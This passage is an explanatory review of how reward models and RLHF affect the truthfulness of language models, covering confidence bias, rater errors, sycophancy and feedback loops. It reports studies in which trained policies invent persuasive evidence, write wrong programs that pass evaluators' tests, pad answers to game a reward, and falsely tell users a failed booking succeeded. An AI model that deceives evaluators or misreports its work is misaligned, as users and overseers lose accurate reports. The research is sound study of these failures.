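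The supervised policy answered a question about *Sam and Friends*, an early television puppet show, by describing a small yellow dog who lives with a boy called Jimmy. The policy trained with the conservative reward model gave a vaguer answer that was nearly right, describing the show as a series of short films featuring puppets.

The 60% threshold helps explain why overestimates do more harm than underestimates. Omitting a claim scores 0, so including it raises the expected reward only if it is more than 60% likely to be true. A claim with a 30% chance of being true has an expected reward of −1.5, so the policy should omit it. A reward model that estimates the chance at 70% gives the claim a score of +0.5, which encourages the policy to include it. An underestimate makes the policy omit a true claim, which leaves the answer less informative but not false.

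The experiment doesn't fully isolate the effect of knowledge. The conservative reward model learned from answers by Llama 2 7B, and the policies were also versions of Llama 2 7B, so its training data resembled the answers it scored. That similarity in style and content may explain some of its advantage. The tests also used one small model, fine-tuned for one task at a time, and Kang and colleagues leave open what happens when a model has only partial knowledge of a subject.

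A conservative reward model can also become outdated. If an operator replaces the policy with one that can answer more questions correctly, many of the new policy's true statements will be unlike the reward model's training data and will get low scores.

### Preference for confident wording

A reward model may have the knowledge to rank two answers correctly and still be influenced by their wording. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) added a line such as "Confidence: 9" to the answers in RewardBench, with instructions explaining the 0-to-10 scale. The paper tested ArmoRM-Llama3-8B, a conventional reward model, and Tulu-2-DPO-7B, a policy that was trained directly on comparisons and can also score answers.

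When two copies of an answer differed only in stated confidence, both reward models favoured the more confident copy, whether people had chosen or rejected the answer. In another test, the rejected answers had confidence scores from 7 to 10 and the chosen ones from 0 to 3. Both models then picked the rejected answer much more often than on the original data.

Leng and colleagues point out that preference datasets seldom contain requests for a confidence score. Raters are therefore very unlikely to have taught the reward models directly to favour a confidence score of 9. The preference presumably generalised from confident wording or from high ratings in other text.

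Leng and colleagues propose two changes to training with PPO (proximal policy optimisation), the reinforcement learning algorithm they used. PPO-M fine-tunes the reward model further. It attaches both a high and a low confidence score to every chosen and rejected answer, and uses the loss

−log σ(r(chosen, high) − r(chosen, low)) − log σ(r(rejected, low) − r(rejected, high)).

This rewards high confidence in chosen answers and low confidence in rejected ones.

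PPO-C leaves the reward model alone and changes the reward calculation. It removes the stated confidence from the answer, obtains a score r̂ for the rest, and compares this with a running average r̄ of recent scores. With the confidence s rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, the policy receives

r̂ + 2(r̂ − r̄)(s − 0.5).

With this formula, higher confidence raises the reward for an above-average answer and lowers it for a below-average one. When the confidence s is 0, the policy receives the average r̄ however good the answer is. When s is 1, the reward is twice as far from the average as the answer's score. If the average is 0.5, an answer that scores 1.0 receives 1.5 at full confidence, and one that scores 0 receives −0.5.

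The table gives results for Llama 3 8B when it answered without showing its working. Each cell lists the calibration error, then the accuracy.

| Test | Ordinary PPO | PPO-M | PPO-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA (everyday reasoning) | 17.3%, 76.4% | 12.1%, 77.1% | 4.6%, 77.0% |
| SciQ (school science) | 6.8%, 91.1% | 2.7%, 89.8% | 3.2%, 90.6% |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 42.5%, 46.5% | 39.9%, 47.0% | 34.9%, 44.6% |
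| GSM8K (arithmetic problems) | 88.4%, 11.0% | 83.9%, 11.9% | 80.3%, 10.5% |

Both methods reduced the calibration error with little change in accuracy, and scores on a test of general conversation stayed close to those of ordinary PPO. The policy could still be very overconfident. In the arithmetic row, its stated confidence was near certainty, but only about one answer in nine was right. Better calibration also didn't always make stated confidence more useful for telling correct answers from wrong ones. On SciQ, the probability that a correct answer had higher stated confidence than a wrong one fell from 65% to 61% with PPO-M and 59% with PPO-C, where 50% is no better than chance. Lowering confidence on all answers could produce this pattern.

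Leng and colleagues also added the PPO-M loss to direct preference optimisation, the method behind Tulu-2-DPO-7B. Mistral 7B's calibration error on TruthfulQA fell from 29% to 10%. Training on the same extra comparisons without the PPO-M loss lowered it to 21%, so part of the improvement came from the extra data.

None of these methods uses an answer key. PPO-M assumes that the chosen answer deserves confidence, and PPO-C assumes the same of an answer with an above-average score. If raters chose a false answer, PPO-M would train the reward model to prefer that answer with a high confidence score attached.

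### Newer reward models

The preference for confidence has persisted in stronger reward models. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five, including Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which led the RewardBench 2 leaderboard at the time. The test answers began either with "The answer is" or with an admission of not being entirely sure. A good reward model should score the plain correct answer highest, followed by the hedged correct answer, the hedged wrong answer, and the plain wrong answer.

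Hedging the correct answer lowered the reward models' accuracy by 22.6 points on average. Accuracy fell by 9.4 points for an older DeBERTa model, the kind LeVine and colleagues had tested, and by 22.6 to 30.6 points for the four newer models. On arithmetic questions, the leaderboard's top model preferred a hedged correct answer to a plain wrong one only 26.5% of the time. When both answers were wrong, it preferred the hedged one 0.7% of the time. One newer model, however, preferred the hedged wrong answer 63% of the time on the PlausibleQA dataset.

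This penalty depended very little on whether the reward model could answer the question. Even when the top model had ranked the plain answers wrongly, it preferred direct wording in 87% to 100% of cases, depending on the dataset. It did better with explicit labels of low, medium or high confidence. Its preferred label had a correlation of 0.35 with whether the answer was correct, the highest of the five models, while the DeBERTa model's correlation was zero.

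Fein and colleagues removed most of the penalty without retraining. They found the direction in the reward model's internal activations that separates hedged from plain answers, and subtracted each answer's component along it. The penalty fell below 2 points in every model, and average accuracy on RewardBench 2 stayed at 70.1%. The corrected models tended to score plain wording higher on questions they had ranked correctly and hedged wording higher on the others. The models evidently encoded some information about their own reliability, which the preference for direct wording had obscured.

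Reward models can also give high scores to false answers that agree with the user. Fein and colleagues took questions on which a reward model gave the correct answer the highest score, and added a wrong suggestion from the user. The reward models then scored the suggested answer highest in 24% to 63% of cases. The same approach, subtracting a single direction, could not reduce this without also reducing agreement with users who were right, or causing other losses.

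Reward models can also miss errors because of an answer's length. In tests by Fein and colleagues, the DeBERTa model chose the correct solution to an arithmetic problem over an incorrect one 49.5% of the time. After they padded the correct solutions to nearly three times their length, it chose them 83.7% of the time, so it was apparently responding to length. Several newer reward models, trained on data curated to remove this bias, penalise length instead. One model's accuracy fell from 81.2% to 56.2% when the correct solution was the long one.

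Correcting one bias can also strengthen another. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which a small Llama policy was trained on scores from the same top Skywork model, minus a penalty for each token. The answers became shorter as intended, but the policy also became more overconfident and less accurate on TriviaQA. When the policy was trained without the penalty, its confidence and accuracy stayed at their starting levels. A policy therefore does not always learn its reward model's preference for confident wording.

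### Errors that human raters miss

Some of these preferences may come from the people who supplied the labels. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) asked one group of crowdworkers to mark specific errors in 900 texts and another to rate the texts' overall quality from 1 to 5. The texts were news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, mostly written by language models. A regression estimated that refusing a reasonable request lowered the quality rating most, while factual errors and misstatements of the source lowered it much less.

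If a refusal lowers a rating more than a factual error does, c is below −b and the abstention threshold is below zero, so a policy trained on such ratings should guess however little it knows. DeVilling (2025) goes further in *The Polite Liar*, arguing that the structure of RLHF training leads models to invent answers confidently, though the essay reports no new measurements.

Low weight on factual errors could mean that raters notice them and don't mind, or that they don't notice them. To find out, Hosking and colleagues instructed models to write in an assertive or a cautious style, or in complex or simple language. Crowdworkers marked the errors in 1,500 of these texts, and the researchers themselves carefully checked 300 examples for each type of error.

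The crowdworkers missed factual errors that the researchers caught, especially in assertive texts. They reported more factual errors in cautious texts than in texts written without a style instruction, although the researchers found fewer. The cautious texts tended to be shorter and so contained fewer claims that could be false. These comparisons exclude refusals, which were much more common in the cautious style.

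Complex language had no clear effect on how many factual errors the crowdworkers reported. Fewer than 1% of the texts contained language errors, which was too few to assess fluency. Assertiveness had a correlation of 0.68 with the quality rating, but good answers may simply sound more assertive, so the correlation does not establish that tone caused the higher ratings. The comparison with the researchers' annotations is better evidence, although the researchers knew their own hypothesis and describe their annotations as not strictly unbiased.

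Raters' overall impressions also influenced the errors they reported. When Hosking and colleagues showed raters an answer to a different request, they correctly marked it as irrelevant, but they also reported more factual errors in it. Being off topic doesn't make a statement false, and the instructions had told raters to judge facts independently of the request. Asking raters separately about factual accuracy therefore does not guarantee that their overall impressions won't affect their judgments of it.

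### Facts that have changed

Neither Kang and colleagues nor Fein and colleagues tested reward models on facts that changed after training, so their results are only a basis for predicting how reward models would score such facts. A fact can be new in two ways, and the prediction is different for each.

If someone becomes a head of government after the reward model's training ends, the training data doesn't cover that person's time in office. The model therefore gives similar scores to true and false claims about the new government, and the training data determines whether those scores are high or low.

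A fact that has replaced an older one is harder to handle because the subject looks familiar. The 2021 reward model from the population example was trained on many texts in which China is the largest country, so its judgment isn't a blind guess. Suppose a reward model trained to judge truth gives "China" a 90% chance of being correct and "India" 10%. Under the scheme of +2, −3 and 0, it scores the outdated answer +1.5, abstention 0 and the correct answer −2.5. Conservative training doesn't prevent this, because it lowers scores only on subjects unfamiliar to the model.

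Putting a current document in the prompt might help, but only if the reward model uses it. The one that LeVine and colleagues tested made little use of its source texts. Their experiment can't show whether a document would override what larger reward models learned in pretraining.

### Which of these faults would more labels correct?

An operator who finds false answers with high scores may respond by collecting more judgements of the policy's current answers from the same kind of raters. Whether this helps depends on what caused the high scores.

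| Cause | Type of fault | Effect of more labels of the same kind |
|---|---|---|
| Fact has changed and raters know it | Drift | Corrects the scores |
| Fact has changed and raters don't know it | Feedback bias | Confirms the old answer |
| Raters miss errors in assertive answers | Feedback bias | Reproduces the error more precisely |
| Reward model lacks the knowledge | Often present from the start; drift if unfamiliar subjects become more common | Corrects the average score but not the ranking |
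| Reward model prefers confidence more than raters do | Often present from the start; drift if the policy's wording becomes more confident | Helps if the new comparisons vary the wording |

If 60% of raters prefer a confident false answer to a hedged correct one, a reward model that fits their preferences perfectly scores the false answer higher by log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. Collecting more labels only makes this wrong ranking more certain, because the chance that a sample happens to favour the correct answer falls from about 2% with 100 judgements to practically zero with 10,000.

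New labels only partly correct errors caused by missing knowledge, even if every label is correct. If 30% of the current policy's claims that are unfamiliar to the reward model are true, enough new labels will move the reward model's guess for such claims to about 0.3, and it will stop overrating them on average. But it will still give about 0.3 to both an obscure composer's real birthplace and an invented one. A label can teach it that composer's birthplace, but it will still have to guess for other obscure composers.

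## Does training on those scores make a model state more falsehoods?

Training on scores from a reward model that overrates false answers does not always make the policy less truthful. The policy may seldom write the answers that the reward model overrates, and the same training may correct other mistakes. Training can also change how people respond to false answers without changing how many the policy gives.

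Suppose that before training, a policy wrongly names China as the most populous country in 20 of 100 answers. After training, it might make more false statements, naming China in 30. It might still name China in 20 but add an invented United Nations table each time, so that more readers believe it. Or it might do as well as before when the user gives no opinion, but agree more often when a user insists that China is still the most populous. Most experiments measure only one of these outcomes, and a result for one may not hold for the others.

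### How often the answers are false

The best-known evidence that RLHF reduces false statements comes from InstructGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) examined tasks such as summarisation, in which the answer should contain only information from the prompt. OpenAI's announcement of the model reported that GPT-3 made up information in 41% of these answers and InstructGPT in 17%. However, the version trained only with supervised fine-tuning, without a reward model, did so in 8%.

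On TruthfulQA, the test of common misconceptions, however, GPT-3 gave truthful and informative answers to 22% of the questions, the supervised version to 21%, and InstructGPT to 41%. InstructGPT therefore did better than GPT-3 on both tests, but the reinforcement learning stage roughly doubled the rate of made-up information on the other test as well as the rate of truthful and informative answers on TruthfulQA. The reward model is not the only possible cause, because that stage also used new prompts and mixed in ordinary pretraining text.

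In *More RLHF, More Trust?*, Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2024) trained four open models with up to 7 billion parameters on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, and their accuracy on TruthfulQA's multiple-choice questions fell by an average of 25%. Each model first went through supervised fine-tuning on the preferred answers in the data. It was then trained further, either with PPO and a reward model or with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which has no separate reward model. Most of the fall came from the supervised stage, before the reward model had any influence.

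*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that some false statements originate even earlier, in pretraining, even when the training text contains no errors. It treats a language model as a classifier that accepts a statement as true if the model gives it a probability above some threshold. For a well-calibrated base model, the error rate in its answers is at least roughly twice the rate at which this classifier confuses true and false statements.

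Facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, are especially hard to classify. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, the theory predicts that a base model will get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Kalai and colleagues argue that later training fails to remove these errors because most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". This scoring favours guessing, as did the rewards Kang and colleagues used that penalised abstention as much as a wrong answer. A developer who selects models by such benchmarks would therefore favour models that guess, even if the reward model were perfect.

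Reinforcement learning can also reduce hallucination when the reward depends on whether the output is true. Kang and colleagues used conservative reward models to reduce hallucination in biographies and plots, and other methods reward the factual accuracy of each reasoning step.

### Fewer answers and emptier ones

A fall in false statements can also mean that a model has stopped answering. In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) trained the language model Qwen3-8B on yes-or-no legal questions with a reward based only on how the answer looked. The reward measured how far the answer's counts of citations (weighted 1.0), legal terms (0.7) and words (0.3) were above the starting model's averages. It did not depend on whether the model gave a verdict or whether the verdict was correct.

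Training used GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which samples several answers to a prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. The table compares the model's results on 320 test questions before and after training.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Correct verdict | 50.0% | 7.2% |
| Wrong verdict | 40.0% | 3.8% |
| No readable verdict | 10.0% | 89.1% |
| Citations per answer | 0.06 | 0.61 |
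| Average length | 107 words | 193 words |

Wrong verdicts became rare only because the model rarely gave any verdict. Sahoo and Shenk call this strategic abstention and offer a proof that it is optimal under their reward. But the proof assumes that adding a verdict doesn't change the counts of citations, legal terms and words. On that assumption, a long answer gets the same reward with or without a verdict, so the model gains nothing by withholding one.

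The length limit is a simpler explanation. The prompt asked for the verdict at the end, and generation stopped after 256 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). The reward kept increasing with length up to about 308 words, more than fits within that limit. In the second half of training, answers averaged 250 tokens, so the limit probably cut off many of them before the verdict. Sahoo and Shenk acknowledge that they cannot distinguish this from a learned reluctance to commit. Testing the trained model with a higher limit would distinguish the two.

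Too few verdicts remain to tell whether the model's legal ability changed. Accuracy among these 35 or so was 66%, up from 56% before training. On a smaller test set, accuracy fell from 54% to 20% (one correct verdict out of five).

The extra citations may have introduced new falsehoods. On the smaller test set, the researchers extracted 12 case names, five of which were "Boxx v. Long". All 12 passed a format check, but the researchers did not look them up in a case database, so the number of invented cases is unknown. The reward was a handwritten formula that ignored the verdict completely, which a reward model fitted to preferences would be unlikely to do.

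Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) used a more realistic reward in *Rubric Dropout*, although it was still not a reward model fitted to human preferences. They trained Qwen3-8B on medical questions, each with a rubric listing the criteria for a good answer. GPT-4o-mini, the proxy judge, decided which criteria an answer met, and the reward was the weighted share it accepted. Every 20 training steps, GPT-4o-mini and a stronger gold judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded the model's answers to a separate set of difficult medical questions.

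Both scores rose at first. The gold score peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then declined, while the proxy score kept rising to 72%. The gap between them widened from 29 to 44 percentage points. GPT-4o-mini and the rubrics stayed the same throughout, so the change came from the policy's answers.

Yang and colleagues also measured overclaiming, the share of criteria that the proxy judge accepted and the gold judge rejected. It averaged 40.4% between steps 400 and 600. The opposite disagreement was rare, at no more than 3.1% in a check at step 600.

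Overclaiming is an error by the judge and does not require a false statement from the policy. An answer can fail a medical criterion by leaving out a necessary warning as well as by giving a wrong dose. Late in training, the answers consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists, so missing content may explain much of the decline. The gold judge is also a language model, and a growing bias against the policy's new style could make its score fall while the proxy score rose. A constant bias could not have that effect.

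The paper is named after its remedy, which removes a random selection of criteria from the reward at each training step. All answers to the same prompt are scored on the same remaining criteria, so their rewards stay comparable. A standard layout that satisfies "well organised" earns nothing for doing so on steps that omit that criterion, which makes the layout a less reliable way to gain reward.

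| Average over steps 400–600 | All criteria | About half dropped |
|---|---|---|
| Gold score, medicine | 28.2% | 30.1% |
| Overclaiming, medicine | 40.4% | 37.2% |
| Gold score, science | 50.4% | 57.4% |
| Overclaiming, science | 37.3% | 29.5% |

Dropout slowed the decline but did not stop it. On science questions, the gold score fell 16.4 points from its peak with dropout and 21.5 points without it. Near-duplicate criteria weaken the method because one copy often remains when another is dropped. If three criteria express the same requirement and each has a 50% chance of removal, all three are removed only one time in eight. Removing them as a block raises this to one time in two, and doing so gave better gold scores. Each comparison used one training run per setting.

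### How convincing the false answers are

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether training makes a model's errors harder for people to notice. In one task, a version of Llama 2 7B was given a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. In the other, a 7-billion-parameter coding model wrote programs. Both tasks had trusted answers, so the researchers could compare what people believed with what was correct.

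The researchers trained the question-answering policy against two reward models. The task-specific one was trained on people's judgements of arguments about these passages, and the general one on users' choices on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots. For programming, there were too few human judgements to train a reward model. Instead, the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests for the problem, because they had observed that their evaluators usually wrote a few simple tests.

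The evaluators were 35 people with experience in reading and question answering, and 10 students with programming experience. They had three minutes to judge each answer or ten minutes to judge each program, and did not know whether the policy had produced it before or after RLHF. The false positive rate in the table is the proportion of wrong outputs they accepted as correct, counting only questions that the policy got wrong both before and after training.

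| Reward used in training | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easy tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The policy's correctness barely changed in any of the three cases, but people accepted far more of its wrong outputs. With the task-specific reward model, people's error rate in judging outputs rose above 50%, which is worse than random guessing.

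Reduced effort does not explain this. Evaluators used the full three minutes per question both before and after RLHF, and spent slightly longer on programs from the trained policy (558 seconds, compared with 540).

Both the original and the trained policy invented evidence, but the original's was sometimes irrelevant or nonsensical, while the trained policy's supported its answer. In one example, the trained policy produced detailed statistics about the economic benefits of open-access publishing, and the evaluator cited them as a reason to agree. The original policy also sometimes began by defending one option and ended by defending the other, which made its mistakes easy to catch. Wen and colleagues did not count the invented claims, so training may have increased or reduced their number.

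The trained policy's programs were harder to read and had fewer obvious errors. Some wrong programs passed all three to five tests an evaluator wrote, even though the policy had never seen those tests. Training on two easy tests had evidently taught the policy to pass other simple tests too.

Three minutes is too short to read a 5,000-token passage, so evaluators had to rely heavily on the policy's argument. People with more time would probably catch more errors. But many chatbot users check answers even less carefully, and if they rate those answers, their ratings will contain the same mistakes.

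### Agreement with a user's false claim

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive a condition for when training increases agreement with a false claim. For a prompt that contains such a claim, they divide the reference policy's possible answers into those that agree with the user and those that correct the user. Under the RLHF objective, the best policy multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(r/β) and then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. As before, r is the answer's score and β the strength of the KL penalty. (Shapira and colleagues use β for the inverse of this quantity.)

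Let M₁ be the average of e^(r/β) over the agreeing answers, and M₀ the average over the correcting ones, each weighted by how often the reference policy gives the answer. If the reference policy agrees with probability p, the trained policy agrees with probability

p · M₁ / (p · M₁ + (1 − p) · M₀).

This is greater than p exactly when M₁ is greater than M₀.

Because the averages are of exponentials, a few very high scores can matter more than many low ones. Suppose the reference policy agrees 30% of the time. Every correcting answer scores 1. Most agreeing answers score 0, but one in ten is a charming reply that scores 4, so agreement averages only 0.4 and the reward model scores correction higher on average. With a strong penalty, β = 4, training reduces agreement slightly, to 28%. With the same reward model and β = 1, the charming replies make up most of M₁ and agreement rises to 50%.

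The effect also depends on how often the reference policy already agrees with the false claim. If p is 1% instead of 30%, the same training with β = 1 raises agreement only to 2.3%.

When the KL penalty is strong, the condition reduces to whether agreeing answers score higher on average than correcting ones. Shapira and colleagues trace this difference in scores to the raters. If the log-odds that raters prefer the agreeing answer, averaged over pairs of one agreeing and one correcting answer, are positive, and preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, then a reward model fitted to unlimited data gives agreeing answers the higher average score.

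A reward model can favour correction on average even when most raters prefer the agreeing answer in most pairs. Suppose 60% of raters prefer the agreeing answer in nine pairs out of ten, but only 1% do in the tenth, where the correction is exceptionally clear. The average log-odds of preferring the agreeing answer are then about −0.09.

Human raters only weakly prefer answers that agree with the user, and the strength of this preference varies between datasets. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to rate how strongly the answers in three preference datasets agreed with the user. In Anthropic's data, the preferred answer agreed more than the rejected one in 35.5% of comparisons and less in 24.9%, a difference of 10.6 percentage points. The difference was 8.6 points for Chatbot Arena and 1.5 for Community Alignment, a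 dataset with raters from five countries.

Much of this preference was for agreement with users who were right. When users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, the difference was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena but −2.3 points in Community Alignment, whose raters slightly preferred less agreeable answers. The choice of dataset can therefore determine whether a reward model learns to favour agreement when agreeing is harmful.

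Shapira and colleagues measured the preference for agreement in trained reward models, using prompts in which a user suggests a wrong answer or challenges a correct one. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, then scored them with public reward models. The correcting answers had the higher average score on most prompts, but the agreeing answers did on roughly 30% to 40%.

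They then tested the prediction with best-of-N sampling. Sampling more answers made the selected answer more likely to be sycophantic on prompts where agreement had the higher average score, and less likely on the other prompts. Best-of-N leaves the policy unchanged, so the reward model's scores alone caused these changes. The researchers had sorted the prompts using average scores on answers from a different language model, so the sorting did not guarantee this result.

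The theory also gives the smallest correction that stops training from increasing agreement. It subtracts β · log(M₁/M₀) from the score of every agreeing answer whenever M₁ is larger than M₀. In the example with β = 1, the penalty is 0.85, which returns agreement to 30%. Applying this correction requires a reliable way to recognise both a false claim and agreement with it. Shapira and colleagues did not train a policy with the correction.

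### The stage at which sycophancy appears

Shapira and colleagues' formula starts from a reference policy that already agrees with some false claims. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) looked for the origin of that behaviour in 13 versions of open models from five families. The versions ranged from base models, which had only been pretrained, to the final releases. The main tests used multiple-choice questions and models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

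In their first test, they put a claim such as "I think the answer is B" before the question and measured how far it moved the model's log-odds towards B, separately from whether the model's answer changed. A push of 2 units of log-odds towards B changes the answer if the correct answer starts 1 unit ahead, but not if it starts 5 units ahead. Post-training increased this initial lead by a factor of about two to twenty, depending on the model family and dataset. The final releases therefore often changed their answers less than the base models did, even though the claim moved their log-odds at least as far.

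Every base model already moved towards the option in the claim, and moved further when the claim came from a professor than from an unreliable stranger. Mentioning the option without endorsing it, as in "One of the listed options is B", produced between half and all of the effect of a professor's endorsement.

In the second test, the model answered a question correctly and then received the reply, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." Base models abandoned 20% or fewer of their correct answers at nearly every level of initial certainty. The final releases abandoned more than half of their least certain answers and between 6% and 52% of their most certain ones.

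This tendency was already present after supervised fine-tuning, before any training on preferences. In the Tülu 3 family it was strongest at that stage, and DPO then reduced it. In the OLMo 2 family it grew at every stage. Li and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they asked models whether they agreed with stereotyped statements. Agreement rose from below 40% to above 80% after RLHF, and supervised fine-tuning accounted for most of the increase.

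These results fit the formula from Shapira and colleagues, in which later training can raise or lower agreement only if the model already agrees some of the time. Supervised fine-tuning may supply that initial agreement, but this is a conjecture. Yao and colleagues did not measure rewards, and the two model families they could follow through each stage used DPO for preference training. Their study can therefore show when the behaviour appears, but not whether a reward model causes it.

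### Experiments that change only the reward

Comparing a model before and after RLHF can't separate the effect of the reward from the other effects of training. Isolating the reward's effect requires at least two policies trained from the same starting point with the same method but different rewards. None of the experiments below used a reward model that had become outdated after release, so they test faulty rewards in general, not drift in particular.

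For comparison, Wen and colleagues repeated their training with a reward for correctness. Correctness improved, and the evaluators' false positive rate rose much less than under the original rewards. The choice of reward therefore caused most of the increase in convincing errors.

On the reading task, however, the correctness reward depended only on the chosen option, not on the argument for it. Evaluators generally found the resulting arguments unconvincing and often marked themselves as unsure. Any reward that took the arguments into account, even an accurate one, might have made them more persuasive. The programming comparison is cleaner because both rewards used tests and differed only in whether a program had to pass all of them or just the two easiest. However, neither reward came from a learned reward model.

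Bhattacharjee and colleagues varied only the instructions given to an AI judge. They chose 20 values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, and had Claude Opus write two rubrics for each, one favouring the value and one favouring its opposite. They trained a separate copy of Llama 3.2 3B with each rubric. The rubric favouring social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

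After 1,000 steps, the policies trained to favour the values agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of cases, compared with 36.9% for their counterparts and 37.9% for a policy trained with a neutral judge. The difference was in the same direction for all 20 values, and its average grew from 0.3 percentage points at step 10 to 2.95 at step 1,000. The researchers had chosen these values because they seemed likely to encourage sycophancy. When they chose 20 values at random, the difference was positive for some and negative for others. An ordinary-sounding instruction to a judge can therefore make a policy more sycophantic, but the effect was small even with values chosen to produce it.

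Kang and colleagues ran the closest test of how a learned reward model affects false statements. They compared a standard reward model with a conservative one, but both learned from automatically checked facts rather than human preferences.

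## How could user feedback reinforce false answers from one version to the next?

Most of the experiments so far trained a policy only once. A deployed assistant goes through many versions, and users' reactions to one version can help train the next. If users like a false answer, later versions may give it more often, which gives users more chances to approve it. This loop has five steps, and each happens only if its own condition is met.

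| Link | What must hold |
|---|---|
| The policy gives a user a false answer | The policy also gives true answers to the same question, so feedback can shift the balance |
| The user approves the answer | Users approve false answers more often than true ones |
| The approval becomes training data | The developer trains on users' ratings, and no check removes the false answer |
| The reward model learns to score such answers highly | Other training data does not outweigh the ratings |
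| The next policy gives more of these answers | Nothing else in its training counteracts the reward |

User feedback would spread wrong answers only if people accepted them more often than correct ones. Wen and colleagues' evaluators accepted 65% of one trained policy's wrong answers, so for feedback like theirs to spread wrong answers, people would have to accept less than 65% of correct ones. This could happen when the truth is unwelcome, or when the false answer sounds more certain, since raters tend to reward certainty.

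Reward models usually learn from comparisons between two answers to the same prompt, which the Bradley–Terry loss requires, but a user's thumbs-up applies to a single answer. A developer can instead train a reward model to predict the chance of approval. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) reports a test of this on a live product, where users could leave a "Love" reaction on a message. A policy trained with a moderate weight on the predicted reaction received 9.7% more Love reactions than the baseline. One trained with a large weight received 28% more, but it also began to end conversations unnecessarily. Real users' approval can therefore change a policy through a reward model, although a Love reaction doesn't show whether the answer was true.

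### A numerical illustration

Suppose a policy answers the population question many times and wrongly says "China" in 20% of its answers. Users approve 70% of these false answers and 60% of the others. The developer retrains the policy only on the approved answers, and the new version reproduces their proportions exactly.

Out of 100 answers, users approve 14 false ones and 48 true ones, so the next version gives the false answer 14/62 of the time, or about 23%. If f is the current false share, the next one is

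f′ = 0.7f / (0.7f + 0.6(1 − f)).

Each round multiplies the odds of a false answer by 0.7/0.6, or 7/6. The growth depends only on this ratio, so approval rates of 7% and 6% would have the same effect. The loop therefore doesn't require most users to leave ratings.

| False share after | 0 rounds | 1 round | 5 rounds | 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 20% | 23% | 35% | 54% |
| Checked true answers make up 10% of the training data | 20% | 20% | 22% | 23% |
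| Developer removes one approved false answer in seven | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Developer removes half of the approved false answers | 20% | 13% | 2% | 0.1% |

Removing one in seven of the approved false answers leaves 12 false answers and 48 true ones, so the false share stays at 20%. If checked true answers make up 10% of the training data, the false share grows more slowly and eventually levels off at 30%. If they make up at least a seventh, the false share declines towards zero.

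This is an illustration with invented approval rates, not a forecast. It omits the reward model, the KL penalty and all other training data, and it assumes that the facts and the users stay the same. It also covers only one question. If a policy were always wrong on 20% of questions and always right on the rest, this process would not make it wrong on more of them, because it would never give users a false answer to the other questions to approve.

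Using a reward model could make the false answer's share grow much faster. Suppose the model scores each answer by its log-odds of approval, about 0.85 for the false answer and 0.41 for the true one. Under the RLHF objective, one round then raises the false answer's share from 20% to 28% when β is 1, and to 95% when β is 0.1.

### Errors that survive retraining on correct feedback

In the illustration, the users' feedback is wrong. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, argue that repeated retraining can also fail when the feedback is right, because the policy's answers determine what the reward model learns from. A policy trained to account for this effect would discount an overrated answer, since the answer will lose its extra score once someone has labelled it. Ordinary RLHF ignores the effect, so the policy exploits the current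 score, and its answers then become the data for the next reward model.

They demonstrated the problem with a small neural network as the reward model. Each answer was a point in a ten-dimensional space, and its true reward depended on its distance from a single best point. Each round added five new answers with correct scores to a store that kept only the latest 50, so the reward model learned only from the last ten rounds. The policy first moved towards the best point and then drifted away. Such failures were most likely when the reward model was too small to represent the true reward, and a larger one often did much better.

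Gauthier and colleagues also ran 500 rounds with a Llama policy of about 1 billion parameters, comparing ordinary retraining with a version that penalised the policy for exploiting answers the reward model overrated. On 817 questions from TruthfulQA, an AI judge preferred the corrected policy's answer 440 times and the ordinary policy's 256 times, with 121 ties. The correction relied on the same AI model that supplied the preference labels. A version without this help won by only 242 to 201, with 374 ties. These comparisons are between trained policies, so they do not show whether ordinary retraining made the answers less truthful than at the start.

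### Simulated users who reward a false claim

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, ran most of the feedback loop with simulated users. In each round, Llama 3 8B talked to the users, another language model supplied their ratings, and the researchers trained Llama on the best- and worst-rated conversations. They used Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO), which learns directly from separate good and bad examples, so there was no reward model.

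In one task, the policy tried to book a flight or other service with a software tool, and the tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to give bad ratings when the policy mentioned the error. Over several rounds, the policy learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, to question whether the user should make the trip, or to keep asking for details as if nothing had gone wrong.

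Users approved of the false claim because they rated the conversation before they could discover the truth. A real traveller would eventually find out, but perhaps long after giving a thumbs-up. Training on these ratings would then keep reinforcing false claims unless the developer collected later feedback or checked the tool's records.

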